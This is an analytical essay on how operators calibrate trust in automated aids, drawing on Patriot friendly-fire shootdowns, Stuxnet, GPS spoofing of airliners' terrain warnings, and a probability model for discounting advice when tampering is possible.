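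According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. Other allied crews were already wary of Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on crews who, when a Patriot locked on to them, threw out chaff, manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft to have the lock broken. A pilot can be certain that a radar has locked on without knowing whose it is. Patriot's false alarm on the ground thus led to a misleading threat warning in the air, and the coalition lost a working radar.

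### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computers could keep tracking and classifying, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

They had other reasons for doubt besides the Tornado. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs watched false missile tracks appear on the screens of a battalion in Kuwait. On one occasion an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An officer wrote daily reports about the problem. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones. An internal Army report, later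 posted on a public website by mistake, showed that a battery in Jordan had met false tracks before the war and that nobody had told Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command post, which recorded a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was one of the targets. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary as saying that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Riggs's sources, most of them unnamed, add that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on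 the second battery. The track did not resemble any of the false ones the crews had seen before.

There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, a missile-defence expert at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, calculated targets that did not exist, and matched these to real aircraft nearby. If he is right, the same interference could have produced both batteries' reports, so the second report was not independent of the first and their agreement was poor evidence of a missile.

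The tactical director at the command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement, but either did not know or did not remember under pressure that the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, making the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire, and two interceptors launched immediately. Each had its own seeker to find the target in the last part of its flight. The interceptors found no ballistic missile, homed in on White's aircraft and killed him. Riggs reports that the crews were jubilant and that their screens showed the missile destroyed.

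The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered a launch, but Riggs's sources support Hawley's version. They say the officer ordered the launchers up, which "cocked the gun". None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can replay the sequence as investigators could with the tapes from Vincennes.

Riggs describes two further episodes in which crews responded differently to the same kind of error. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen changed the second F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they checked the flight data first and held their fire. They had more time than the battery at the front, whose interceptors launched before anyone could open the display that shows whether a track is moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The next day, the screen of the battery that had shot White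 down showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, so holding fire was probably right, but the officers would also have ignored a real missile among them.

### Why the switch could not express partial distrust

With two modes and two launcher states, a battery could be in any of four conditions:

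| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

The director seems to have wanted the launchers to be ready but not to fire without approval. Only semi-automatic mode allowed this, and Hawley considers that mode too slow for ballistic missiles. In automatic mode, the same order to ready the launchers allowed them to fire without approval.

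The commanders only partly distrusted Patriot. They had seen it make a fatal mistake, but it had also shot down real missiles, and they still wanted it to defend them. They therefore needed to act quickly on tracks that were almost certainly missiles and check the doubtful ones, but standby applied to every track alike. It blocked launches however strong the evidence was, and lifting it let the system fire on even the weakest evidence. In signal detection terms, switching standby on or off moved the criterion for firing from one extreme to the other but did not improve sensitivity, which would have required someone to look at the track's speed and altitude.

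With the launchers on standby, readying them to fire also meant agreeing to fire. An operator who finished checking first would lose time against a real missile, but readying the launchers early to keep the option of firing would mean losing the check. The pressure to ready the launchers first grew as the supposed missile came closer.

The standby precaution probably did not cause White's death. If the launchers had already been at ready, a battery in automatic mode would presumably have fired at the same track sooner. Standby delayed the shot briefly, but nobody managed to check the data in that time. It may also have misled the director into thinking that a person would still have to approve the shot. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley wrote that standby had become normal practice in some units but was "not a good solution". The Army replaced it with a feature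 called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to engage a track.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, responded more drastically. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, and Hawley concludes that the decision ended Patriot's part in the fighting. This was a blanket rejection of a system that had, by the Defense Science Board's count, stopped at least eight, and probably all nine, of the missiles it engaged. The decision did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

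### Training, software or the tactical director?

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director, because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and obvious hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they were trained to do and what their commanders encouraged. Central Command took no disciplinary action, according to The Washington Post. The board had a point, because speed data were available and another battery used such data to avoid the same mistake. But to abort, the director would have had to reject, within seconds, a track that two batteries had reported and that seemed about to hit one of them. Few people would do that because of a general suspicion that the system sometimes erred.

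In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, with little thought about whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. After 1991 the organisation instead encouraged "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

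Such crews had little chance of calibrating their trust, because nobody had told them where the system was unreliable. Its record could also mislead them. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriots, nine of them against real missiles, so the system was right 82% of the times it fired. If Riggs is correct that the radars produced hundreds of false tracks, most of the missile symbols on the screens were probably false. To judge a new track, a crew needed to know how often such symbols were false, but the Army publicised the 82% figure.

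Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has some stake in this diagnosis. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board similarly emphasized that crews had learned to trust the system. The Board also blamed Mode 4 and the weak links between air-defence systems, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". It recommended repairing the IFF, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control.

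Giving operators more control would not solve everything. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks call for a largely automatic system, and Hawley warns that operators who trust the automation too little in such an attack could be overwhelmed. He now also doubts that training can make people reliable supervisors of a machine that is nearly always right. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but he reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

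Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review), argues that the Pentagon's traditional way of buying software, the waterfall model, set up the crews of both Patriot and Vincennes to fail. In this model, engineers write the requirements first, then design and build the system, and its future operators test it near the end. By then it is usually too late or too expensive to change anything fundamental.

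For Vincennes, the evidence includes the testimony of Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s after serving in the Vietnam War on ships with its forerunners. Jaffe ended up screaming at his boss over the need for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but Aegis went to sea without one. He recalls that the Navy finished its review of the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. US government auditors also found that crews in Aegis tests could guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks. For Patriot, Ding points out that exercises had exposed the poor IFF and tests had revealed the risk of confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, yet both problems remained when the war began. Ding thinks better training would have made little difference, because crews would still have had too little time and information to overrule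 the system.

This explains known defects well, such as the missing altitude display and the loose missile criteria, but it fits the F/A-18 case less well. Ding concedes that interference between radars was hard to foresee during development, and by April 2003 crews had been seeing false tracks for weeks without useful guidance. Earlier software testing would not have fixed that failure to share information. The battery that held its fire had more time, but its example also suggests that habits of checking can matter. A few accidents cannot show how much riskier the waterfall model is, since the same process produced the system that intercepted the Iraqi missiles. Ding's contrasting example of success, planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, comes from a single operation.

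The two explanations overlap. Ding draws heavily on Hawley, who himself complains of an "irreversible waterfall" in military procurement. The switch central to the standby episode required both a design fault and a decision in the field. Designers had given Patriot an automatic mode that gave operators few points to intervene, and commanders then tried to use it for something subtler than it allowed.

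### Friendly-fire losses from 2024 to 2026

No published finding attributes the 2003 losses to enemy manipulation. The Army briefing that Government Executive obtained mentions "jammed" transponders, but it is referring to tests and exercises in which too many IFF queries had overloaded them.

On 21 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook F/A-18s from their own carrier group for a threat and fired two missiles at them. One missile hit an aircraft, whose two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second aircraft. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the data link between ships and aircraft went down for about three hours that evening, IFF faults had persisted for weeks, and observers on the cruiser thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the link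 and the IFF were working properly. As in the Tornado shootdown, the crew gave too much weight to the absence of a friendly identification. The published causes are faulty equipment, rushed training and poor communication. Manipulation is not among them, but the Navy redacted many of the conclusions.

Friendly fire also brought down three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* links the incident to the dangers of AI but treats its cause as unknown, so the incident is not yet evidence about AI or manipulation.

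On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks, and its pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). The assessment does not identify whether a person or a system made the error, or mention any interference by Iran, and the full investigation is still under way.

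## What have real attacks cost, when operators believed their instruments and when they stopped?

Nobody had tampered with Aegis or Patriot, but a computer worm called Stuxnet tampered with the controls at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium, and the operators saw normal readings while their machines broke. Security researchers found the worm in 2010, and American officials later told reporters that the United States and Israel had built it.

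Natanz used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, which fail if their speed or internal pressure strays too far from normal. Small industrial computers ran them and sent readings to the control room. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer who analysed the worm, described two forms of the attack. An early version recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while the pressure in the centrifuges rose. A later version changed the rotors' speed while the control-room screens kept showing the old one. The alarm software used the same readings as the screens, so it gave no warning.

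Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The physicist David Albright and colleagues linked the removals to Stuxnet. The timing and the code fit that explanation, but centrifuges of this type also broke often without sabotage. Those ordinary breakages helped hide the worm, because the staff already had an explanation for each new failure. Langner thought that people in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection. Listening would have given them a check that the worm could not corrupt, but they had no reason to try it while the screens looked normal.

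The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Iranians had eventually come to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. Human observers are hard to hack, but they notice far less than working sensors would.

### Crews led off course

False satellite positions can mislead a crew in much the same way. In 2013, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas and his colleagues tested this on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. They fed its receivers a position that drifted slowly to one side. The crew steered to correct the apparent drift, which took the yacht off its real course. The chart display still showed it on track, and no alarm sounded. Because the researchers controlled the signal, we know that it caused the deviation.

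The cause is less certain for the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea in May 2025. The maritime-data company Windward blamed GPS interference, citing erratic positions the ship had broadcast. Such broadcasts normally use the position from the ship's own satellite receiver, so they are good evidence that the receiver was wrong. They don't show what the officers were steering by, or whether they had checked the radar. Interference was very probably present, and it is a plausible but unproven cause of the grounding.

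The evidence from aviation covers far more cases. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, estimates that 41,000 flights received false positions between 15 July and 15 August 2024. Some aircraft turned off their routes, and their pilots often learned of it only from air traffic control. In September 2023, one aircraft nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base. If it had flown on, an air-defence crew might have had to judge an unexplained aircraft within minutes, as the crew of Vincennes did. Several other crews reported almost landing on the wrong parallel runway because their cockpit map had shifted.

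Controllers could often use radar to check an aircraft's position when the crew could not. One control centre received 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing in the first seven months of 2024. In 382 of those cases, controllers had to give the crew headings because the aircraft could no longer navigate by itself. This worked, but it left controllers with the extra work of guiding these aircraft, sometimes several at once.

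OPSGROUP found no case of anyone targeting a civil aircraft. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, describes civil operators as affected but not directly targeted. Military units send most of the false signals to confuse drones, missiles and ships, and airliners pick them up as well. Nobody times these signals to catch an airline crew at a bad moment, so the record so far probably understates what an attacker could do by choosing the moment, like the patient attacker Brown and Cox describe.

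An attacker can also benefit from operators' mistaken beliefs without tampering with their instruments. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American troops at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* that an American drone had been returning to the base at the same time. The defenders may have confused the two, and they did not try to shoot the attacker down. But this preliminary account came from two anonymous officials, which is too little to establish mistaken identity. The officials also said that the attacking drone flew in low, which might have kept the defenders from noticing it. If they did mistake it for their own, their error resembled the one aboard USS Stark, whose officers expected an approaching aircraft to be harmless.

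### How a false position becomes a "pull up" warning

In March 2024, the captain of an airliner over Pakistan heard a "pull up" alarm at 32,000 feet (The Wall Street Journal, 2024). No mountain is that high, so the warning had to be false. It came from the ground proximity warning system, which over several decades has made it rare for crews to fly a working aircraft into the ground.

The system has two parts. The basic part bounces radio waves off the ground to measure the aircraft's height, and warns if the ground is getting closer too fast. It cannot detect a cliff ahead. The enhanced part compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored terrain map and warns of high ground ahead. It relies on GPS for the altitude.

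A false alarm usually begins with jamming. The aircraft's receiver loses the real satellites, searches for new ones and picks up the false signals instead. It then passes a wrong position, time and altitude to other systems as if they were correct. The warning computer may place the aircraft at the wrong point on its map, or at the right point but the wrong height. Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet and the receiver puts it at 2,000. If the map shows a 4,000-foot ridge ahead, the computer calculates that a crash is imminent and sounds a "pull up" warning, even though nothing in the computer is broken.

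Conversely, if the false altitude is too high, a real ridge may produce no warning. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists both false "pull up" calls and missing ones among the possible effects. Spoofing can therefore cause errors of both commission and omission through the same aid.

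| | Basic warning | Look-ahead warning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of height | Radio waves reflected from the ground | GPS altitude |
| What it can detect | Ground rising below the aircraft | High ground ahead |
| Under jamming | Works | Not available |
| Under spoofing | Works | May sound falsely or stay silent |
| If the crew inhibits look-ahead | Works | Off |

At cruise height a crew can tell that the terrain warning is false, because the ordinary altimeter measures air pressure and doesn't use satellites. The same warning is much harder to judge on a night approach in cloud, when the aircraft really is lower than the nearest hilltops. The pressure altimeter still gives the height, but the crew also needs to know where the hills are, and the false position may have shifted the map on the screen.

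### Why the fault outlasts the signal

False alarms often come hours after the aircraft has left the affected area. According to OPSGROUP, crews get surprise alarms near their destination because the warning computer can keep the false position or altitude even after the GPS receiver has recovered.

The receiver may also seem to have recovered when it has not. Each navigation satellite broadcasts data about its own orbit, which the receiver keeps until they expire. Spoofing can leave the receiver with false orbits for some satellites and an expiry time well in the future. When the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, the receiver may at first be using other satellites, whose data are sound, so the position and clock look right. An hour or more later, some of those satellites have set and others have risen, including ones for which the receiver still holds a false orbit. It does not replace the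 false data because they have not expired. A built-in consistency check can exclude a single satellite with a false orbit, but as more of them rise, the calculated position gets steadily worse.

In one example from OPSGROUP, a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 encountered spoofing early on, and its recorded track was erratic for the rest of the journey. Neither a healthy receiver nor ordinary drift would produce such a track, and the same service had shown a normal one in May. OPSGROUP considers stale orbital data a plausible but unproven explanation. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

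This makes calibrated trust very hard to achieve. To have the temporal specificity Lee and See describe, an operator's trust must rise again once the aid is reliable, but a pilot sees the same normal display whether or not the receiver has recovered. Only a full reset ensures that it has, and some crews cannot do one in flight because their aircraft's circuit breakers are outside the cockpit. Many crews who can reach the breakers have been resetting the equipment without official approval.

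### How crews learn to ignore the warning

Airlines train pilots to obey a "pull up" warning without stopping to consider whether it is true. That makes sense when the warning is rare and usually genuine, but once spoofing makes false warnings common, obeying them causes problems. At the control centre with 2,021 reports, controllers recorded 36 terrain warnings due to spoofing and eight climbs without clearance. These are minimum figures, because they include only what controllers reported.

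If a climb in response to a terrain alarm brings the aircraft close to another, the alarm suppresses some of the instructions that would keep the two apart. At cruise height the air is thin and an aircraft has little spare speed, so pulling up hard can bring it close to a stall. Some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed had fallen rapidly into the red. Passengers and cabin crew may not be wearing seat belts.

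Crews are therefore right to ignore the alarm at 35,000 feet, and they are often allowed to prevent it. OPSGROUP advises them to inhibit the look-ahead function during cruise where their airline's procedures allow, since they don't need it while the ground is miles below. Ignoring the alarm becomes dangerous during descent. Some crews have reported alarms that continued from cruise until landing and could not be silenced. The warning was certainly false when it started, but by 4,000 feet the crew can no longer be sure, and they have been ignoring it for an hour.

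OPSGROUP concluded that crews were getting used to doubting warnings and reacting late. It also feared that they would take genuine warnings less seriously, including those from the basic system, which spoofing does not affect. Discounting an uncorrupted aid because it uses the same voice as a corrupted one would be a step towards blanket rejection. Some crews also reported missing other valid warnings among the many that spoofing had set off.

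These conclusions rest mostly on what crews reported. The workgroup's survey drew 1,997 responses, nearly all from pilots. Of these, 69% rated their concern about safety as very high or extreme, and 77% reported at least a moderate effect on workload. Pilots who had encountered spoofing had more reason to answer, and OPSGROUP cautions that the 74% of respondents who had encountered it do not represent the share among all crews. A survey of opinions also cannot measure how much longer pilots take to respond to a true warning. The survey is good evidence that many experienced people had noticed a loss of trust, but it gives only a weak indication of how large that loss was.

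Aviation-safety officials told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had not posed major safety risks. But OPSGROUP complained of complacency across much of the industry. The disagreement is partly about what to count. The officials could point to the absence of serious accidents, while the workgroup worried about a smaller safety margin, which can persist for years before an accident reveals it.

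### The record in 2025 and 2026

Interference continued. On flights monitored by IATA, the airlines' trade association, the rate of GPS signal loss rose from 28 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56 in 2024. The provisional rate for 2025 was 57, so the sharp rise may have levelled off at about twice the 2021 rate. But these figures measure lost signals, which jamming causes more directly than spoofing does. IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing. It had proposed an analysis of the false terrain warnings that interference triggers but had not yet done it, and had published no count of these warnings two and a half years after they became a serious problem.

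IATA says that military units are the largest source of deliberate interference and that some states have persisted despite requests from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. It asks states to give high priority to the protective measures in ICAO's manual. Pilots can do little to stop the interference, so they still have to choose between alarms they doubt and no look-ahead alarm.

European regulators describe interference as part of normal operations. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a July post on the community site of the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, mentions terrain-warning anomalies among the effects, but stresses that aircraft remain fully controllable and that the interference does not mean flying is becoming unsafe. Franklin adds that crews may not know at first whether their own aircraft has a fault or there is interference across the area. The difference matters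 to a pilot deciding how far to trust the next warning, because spoofing can corrupt both of the aircraft's receivers at once.

GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the tools to detect interference as it happens and can investigate only after someone reports it. FAA officials blamed their budget. GAO made nine recommendations, beginning with a full assessment of the threats.

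GAO's American examples also show how hard it can be to tell an attack from an accident. GAO describes two incidents in 2022 as attacks: spoofing near Dallas that delayed more than 230 departures, and jamming of Denver's airport. But the business-aviation association NBAA (2026) attributes the Denver jamming to an unauthorised transmitter broadcasting on the GPS frequency, which does not necessarily imply hostile intent. In a third GAO example, from 2012, a truck driver passing Newark accidentally interfered with the airport's equipment.

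### Lost signals in New Mexico and false alerts in Washington

Two American cases since 2025 have drawn attention to interference with aircraft, but neither involved an enemy or showed pilots distrusting a true warning.

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flew into a mountain in New Mexico, killing two pilots and two nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, as it had announced beforehand. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the crew reported losing GPS, and the controller gave them headings. The military stopped jamming at the controllers' request. The crew then said they could see Ruidoso, their destination, and would land visually, so the controllers told the military it could resume. Five minutes later, on a moonless night, the aircraft hit the mountain about 230 feet below a radio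 station near the summit.

The NTSB has not determined the cause of the King Air crash and will not do so before its final report in 2027, according to Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the American association of aircraft owners and pilots (AOPA), therefore goes further than the evidence in calling it apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. The retired airline pilot John Cox told Funk that losing GPS should not lead to losing an aircraft, so other factors must have contributed. The preliminary report does not mention terrain-warning equipment. If the aircraft carried a look-ahead system that needed GPS, the jamming could have disabled it, but nobody has yet established that. The crew knew that GPS had failed, which a crew receiving spoofed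 signals might not.

The jamming may have been a precaution against spoofing. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands range, explains that the Army sometimes transmits false signals there and surrounds them with powerful jamming so that they do not mislead civil aircraft. He thinks the air ambulance probably encountered this jamming. If so, the Army had judged on the pilots' behalf that a crew with no GPS position was safer than a crew with a false one. That is reasonable if the crew has other means of navigation and uses them, but the jamming deprived every aircraft in a very large area of working GPS.

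The Washington case involved the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport received such orders although there was nothing to avoid. A collision there had killed 67 people a month earlier. Senator Ted Cruz said the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the false orders by testing counter-drone equipment on a similar frequency. According to Fortune (2025), he called the effect inadvertent, although the FAA had warned against using the frequency. FlightGlobal reported that the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account. The Secret Service told Flying magazine that it had not tested anything in the region that day.

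House Transportation Committee Democrats later wrote that the FAA had determined that the Secret Service operated its system outside the agreed limits. In their letter, they counted ten false orders and three aircraft that broke off their landings, according to C-UAS Hub's *Senior US lawmakers allege improper C-UAS usage risked American lives*. This account comes from politicians and the FAA, not from an NTSB investigation. It suggests that at least some crews still complied, as they should have so soon after a real collision. We don't know whether any of them hesitated the next time.

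### Who pays, and what goes uncounted

The attackers at Natanz wanted to damage the plant whose operators believed their instruments, but the airline crews and passengers affected by spoofing are mostly bystanders. A military unit that spoofs a drone benefits at once and near its own base, while the false alarm may sound in an airliner hours later, on approach to an airport on another continent. The unit has little reason to consider this harm and may never hear about it. Manufacturers and airlines can reduce the harm, but they have to pay for new receivers and training because of signals that somebody else sends.

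When operators trust a false reading, the mistake usually leaves evidence. Inspectors could count the missing centrifuges, and a controller can see an uncleared climb on radar. A pilot's late response to a true warning leaves much less. If the aircraft clears the ridge by 200 feet instead of 600, the passengers notice nothing and the crew may still think the alarm was false. The flight recorder holds the data, but someone would have to examine it and work out that this warning, among many false ones, was real.

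Accident statistics are a poor guide to the effect of distrust because genuine emergencies are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of airlines has 20 flights a year in which only a prompt response to a true warning prevents a crash. If crews respond too late 1% of the time, the airlines can expect 0.2 crashes a year. If distrust raises the figure to 3%, they can expect 0.6. The risk has tripled, but the chance of a year without a crash has fallen only from 82% to 54%. With any emergency this rare, it would take many years of records to detect the change, and by then the spoofing and the equipment would both be different.

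After a crash, investigators can establish that an alarm was prone to sound needlessly, and sometimes that the crew had switched it off. It is much harder to show that a pilot hesitated because of false alarms on earlier flights, especially if that pilot is dead. When a commuter aircraft flew into a mountain near Togiak, Alaska, in 2016 and killed three people, the NTSB listed poor protection against nuisance terrain alerts among the safety issues. Even without tampering, the system was prone to such alerts on flights that legitimately stayed low.

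Crew reports could fill part of the gap, but distrust reduces those too. Pilots told OPSGROUP that they saw spoofing so often that they had stopped reporting it. AOPA searched a US database of voluntary safety reports and found about half a dozen reports of GPS interference a year up to 2023, 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IATA's automatic recordings show no such fall in 2025. The drop in reports could easily be chance, but it is also consistent with crews having begun to regard interference as normal.

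## How much should advice be discounted when tampering is possible?

Airline crews in spoofed airspace hear both true and false alarms, so they should neither believe every alarm nor dismiss them all. An operator can use probability theory to work out how much to trust an aid. This requires rough estimates of how well the aid works when nobody interferes, how likely it is that somebody is interfering now, and what that person would make the aid do.

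### The discount for a single output

An alarm's weight as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the alarm is when there is a threat than when there isn't. The odds of a threat after the alarm are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose an intact aid has a hit rate H of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate F of 0.05, and that 5% of cases are real threats. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of H/F = 0.9/0.05 = 18. The odds of a threat start at 1 to 19 and rise to 18 to 19, which is a probability of 49%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of (1 − H)/(1 − F) = 0.105, which lowers the probability from 5% to 0.6%.

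Now let q be the compromise probability, the operator's probability that an adversary controls the output at this moment. An adversary in control sounds the alarm with probability a1 if the threat is real and a0 if it is not. An alarm can therefore come from the intact aid or from the adversary, and its ratio becomes

[(1 − q)H + q·a1] / [(1 − q)F + q·a0].

The ratio for silence follows in the same way:

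[(1 − q)(1 − H) + q(1 − a1)] / [(1 − q)(1 − F) + q(1 − a0)].

At q = 10%, the result depends heavily on what the adversary is trying to do:

| Adversary's behaviour | a1 | a0 | Ratio of an alarm | Threat after alarm | Ratio of silence | Threat after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary (q = 0) | – | – | 18 | 49% | 0.105 | 0.6% |
| Always alarms | 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 25% | 0.105 | 0.6% |
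| Always suppresses | 0 | 0 | 18 | 49% | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| Always says the opposite of the truth | 0 | 1 | 5.6 | 23% | 0.22 | 1.2% |

An adversary who makes the aid always sound an alarm hardly changes how often real threats set it off, since they already did so 90% of the time. But harmless cases now set it off 14.5% of the time instead of 5%, which cuts the alarm's likelihood ratio by about two thirds. Silence keeps its full value because only an intact aid is ever silent. If the adversary suppresses alarms instead, alarms keep their full value because only an intact aid sounds them, but silence becomes about half as reassuring.

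So there is no single discount for a 10% chance of tampering. An operator who discounted every output by the same amount would trust some too much and others too little. It helps to ask first which mistake would benefit the adversary. Someone who wants a crew to climb will forge alarms, while someone flying a drone towards a base will try to prevent them. The officers aboard Vincennes who suspected camouflage had the second kind of deception in mind, with a civil radio code used to hide a threat. Where the interference is a by-product, as with most spoofing of airliners, a1 and a0 describe how the false signal happens to affect the equipment, which may be both to cause false alarms and to prevent real ones.

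The formula also limits how much a better aid can help. If the adversary always triggers an alarm, even an aid with no misses or false alarms gives an alarm a ratio of only 1/q. At q = 10% that ratio is 10, and an alarm raises the probability of a threat to 34%, compared with 25% for the ordinary aid. Keeping the ordinary aid but cutting q to 1% would raise the probability to 44%. When tampering is a real possibility, a buyer may therefore gain more from better security than from better accuracy.

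### Why a clever adversary would not make the aid reliably wrong

At low values of q, the most damaging adversary is one who always gives the opposite of the truth. As q rises, the alarm's ratio falls. It reaches 1, where the alarm carries no information, when (1 − q)(H − F) = q(a0 − a1). For the example aid, this gives 0.85(1 − q) = q, so q is about 46%.

Beyond that point, more tampering makes the aid informative again, but with its signals reversed. At q = 80%, an alarm lowers the probability of a threat from 5% to about 1%, and silence raises it to 19%. An operator who knew this could treat silence as the warning. An adversary with firm control of an aid does better to make alarms equally frequent whether or not there is a threat, because the operator can then learn nothing from them.

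Engineers who study sensor networks have found a similar threshold. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) proves that at least 50% of the sensors must be compromised ("Byzantine") to "blind" the centre that combines their reports, so that it can do no better than guess from the base rate. The threshold is 50% rather than 46% because these attackers reverse their own sensors' readings, which are sometimes wrong. An adversary who knows the truth and reports the opposite needs to control a slightly smaller share.

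Reversing a suspect aid's advice is risky in practice, because the operator has to be right about the adversary's plan as well as about q. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, uses a story from the Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The general Cao Cao, fleeing a lost battle, can take the main road or the rougher Huarong Road, where his enemy has laid an ambush and lit fires in plain sight. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff to scare him away, chooses that road and runs into the ambush. The fires were a true signal, and his enemy had counted on him to disbelieve it. An operator who suspects that an aid's ratio may have fallen below 1 should therefore look for other evidence and give the aid no weight in either direction.

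An adversary who wants operators to keep consulting the aid has another reason to let it give some accurate advice. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a mathematical model of double agents, describes a "corridor of survival", the range of beliefs within which both intelligence agencies keep using the same person. In the model, the arrangement always collapses eventually, partly because both agencies keep learning. A compromised aid has to remain believable to only one side, but it must still be believable enough for operators to use it.

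### When does the discount change the decision?

Whether a 25% chance of a threat justifies action depends on how bad each possible error would be. Let c_f be the loss from acting on a false alarm and c_m the loss from missing a real threat. If the probability of a threat is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)c_f from acting and p·c_m from holding back. Acting has the lower expected loss when p exceeds c_f/(c_f + c_m).

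If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the operator should act above 25%. An alarm from the intact example aid gives 49%, so the operator should act on it. With an adversary who always alarms, the probability falls to 25% when q is just under 10%, and above that the same alarm no longer justifies action. The break-even value of q moves a great deal with the costs:

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Act if the threat is more probable than | Stop acting on alarms when q exceeds |
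|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Do not act even if the aid is intact |
| 2 | 33% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 17% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 47% |
| 20 | 5% | Never stop |

In the last row, a miss is so harmful that the 5% base rate alone justifies action, and an alarm from this adversary never lowers the probability below that. A terrain alarm while flying in cloud belongs towards the bottom of the table, and a decision to fire on what may be a friendly aircraft belongs much nearer the top.

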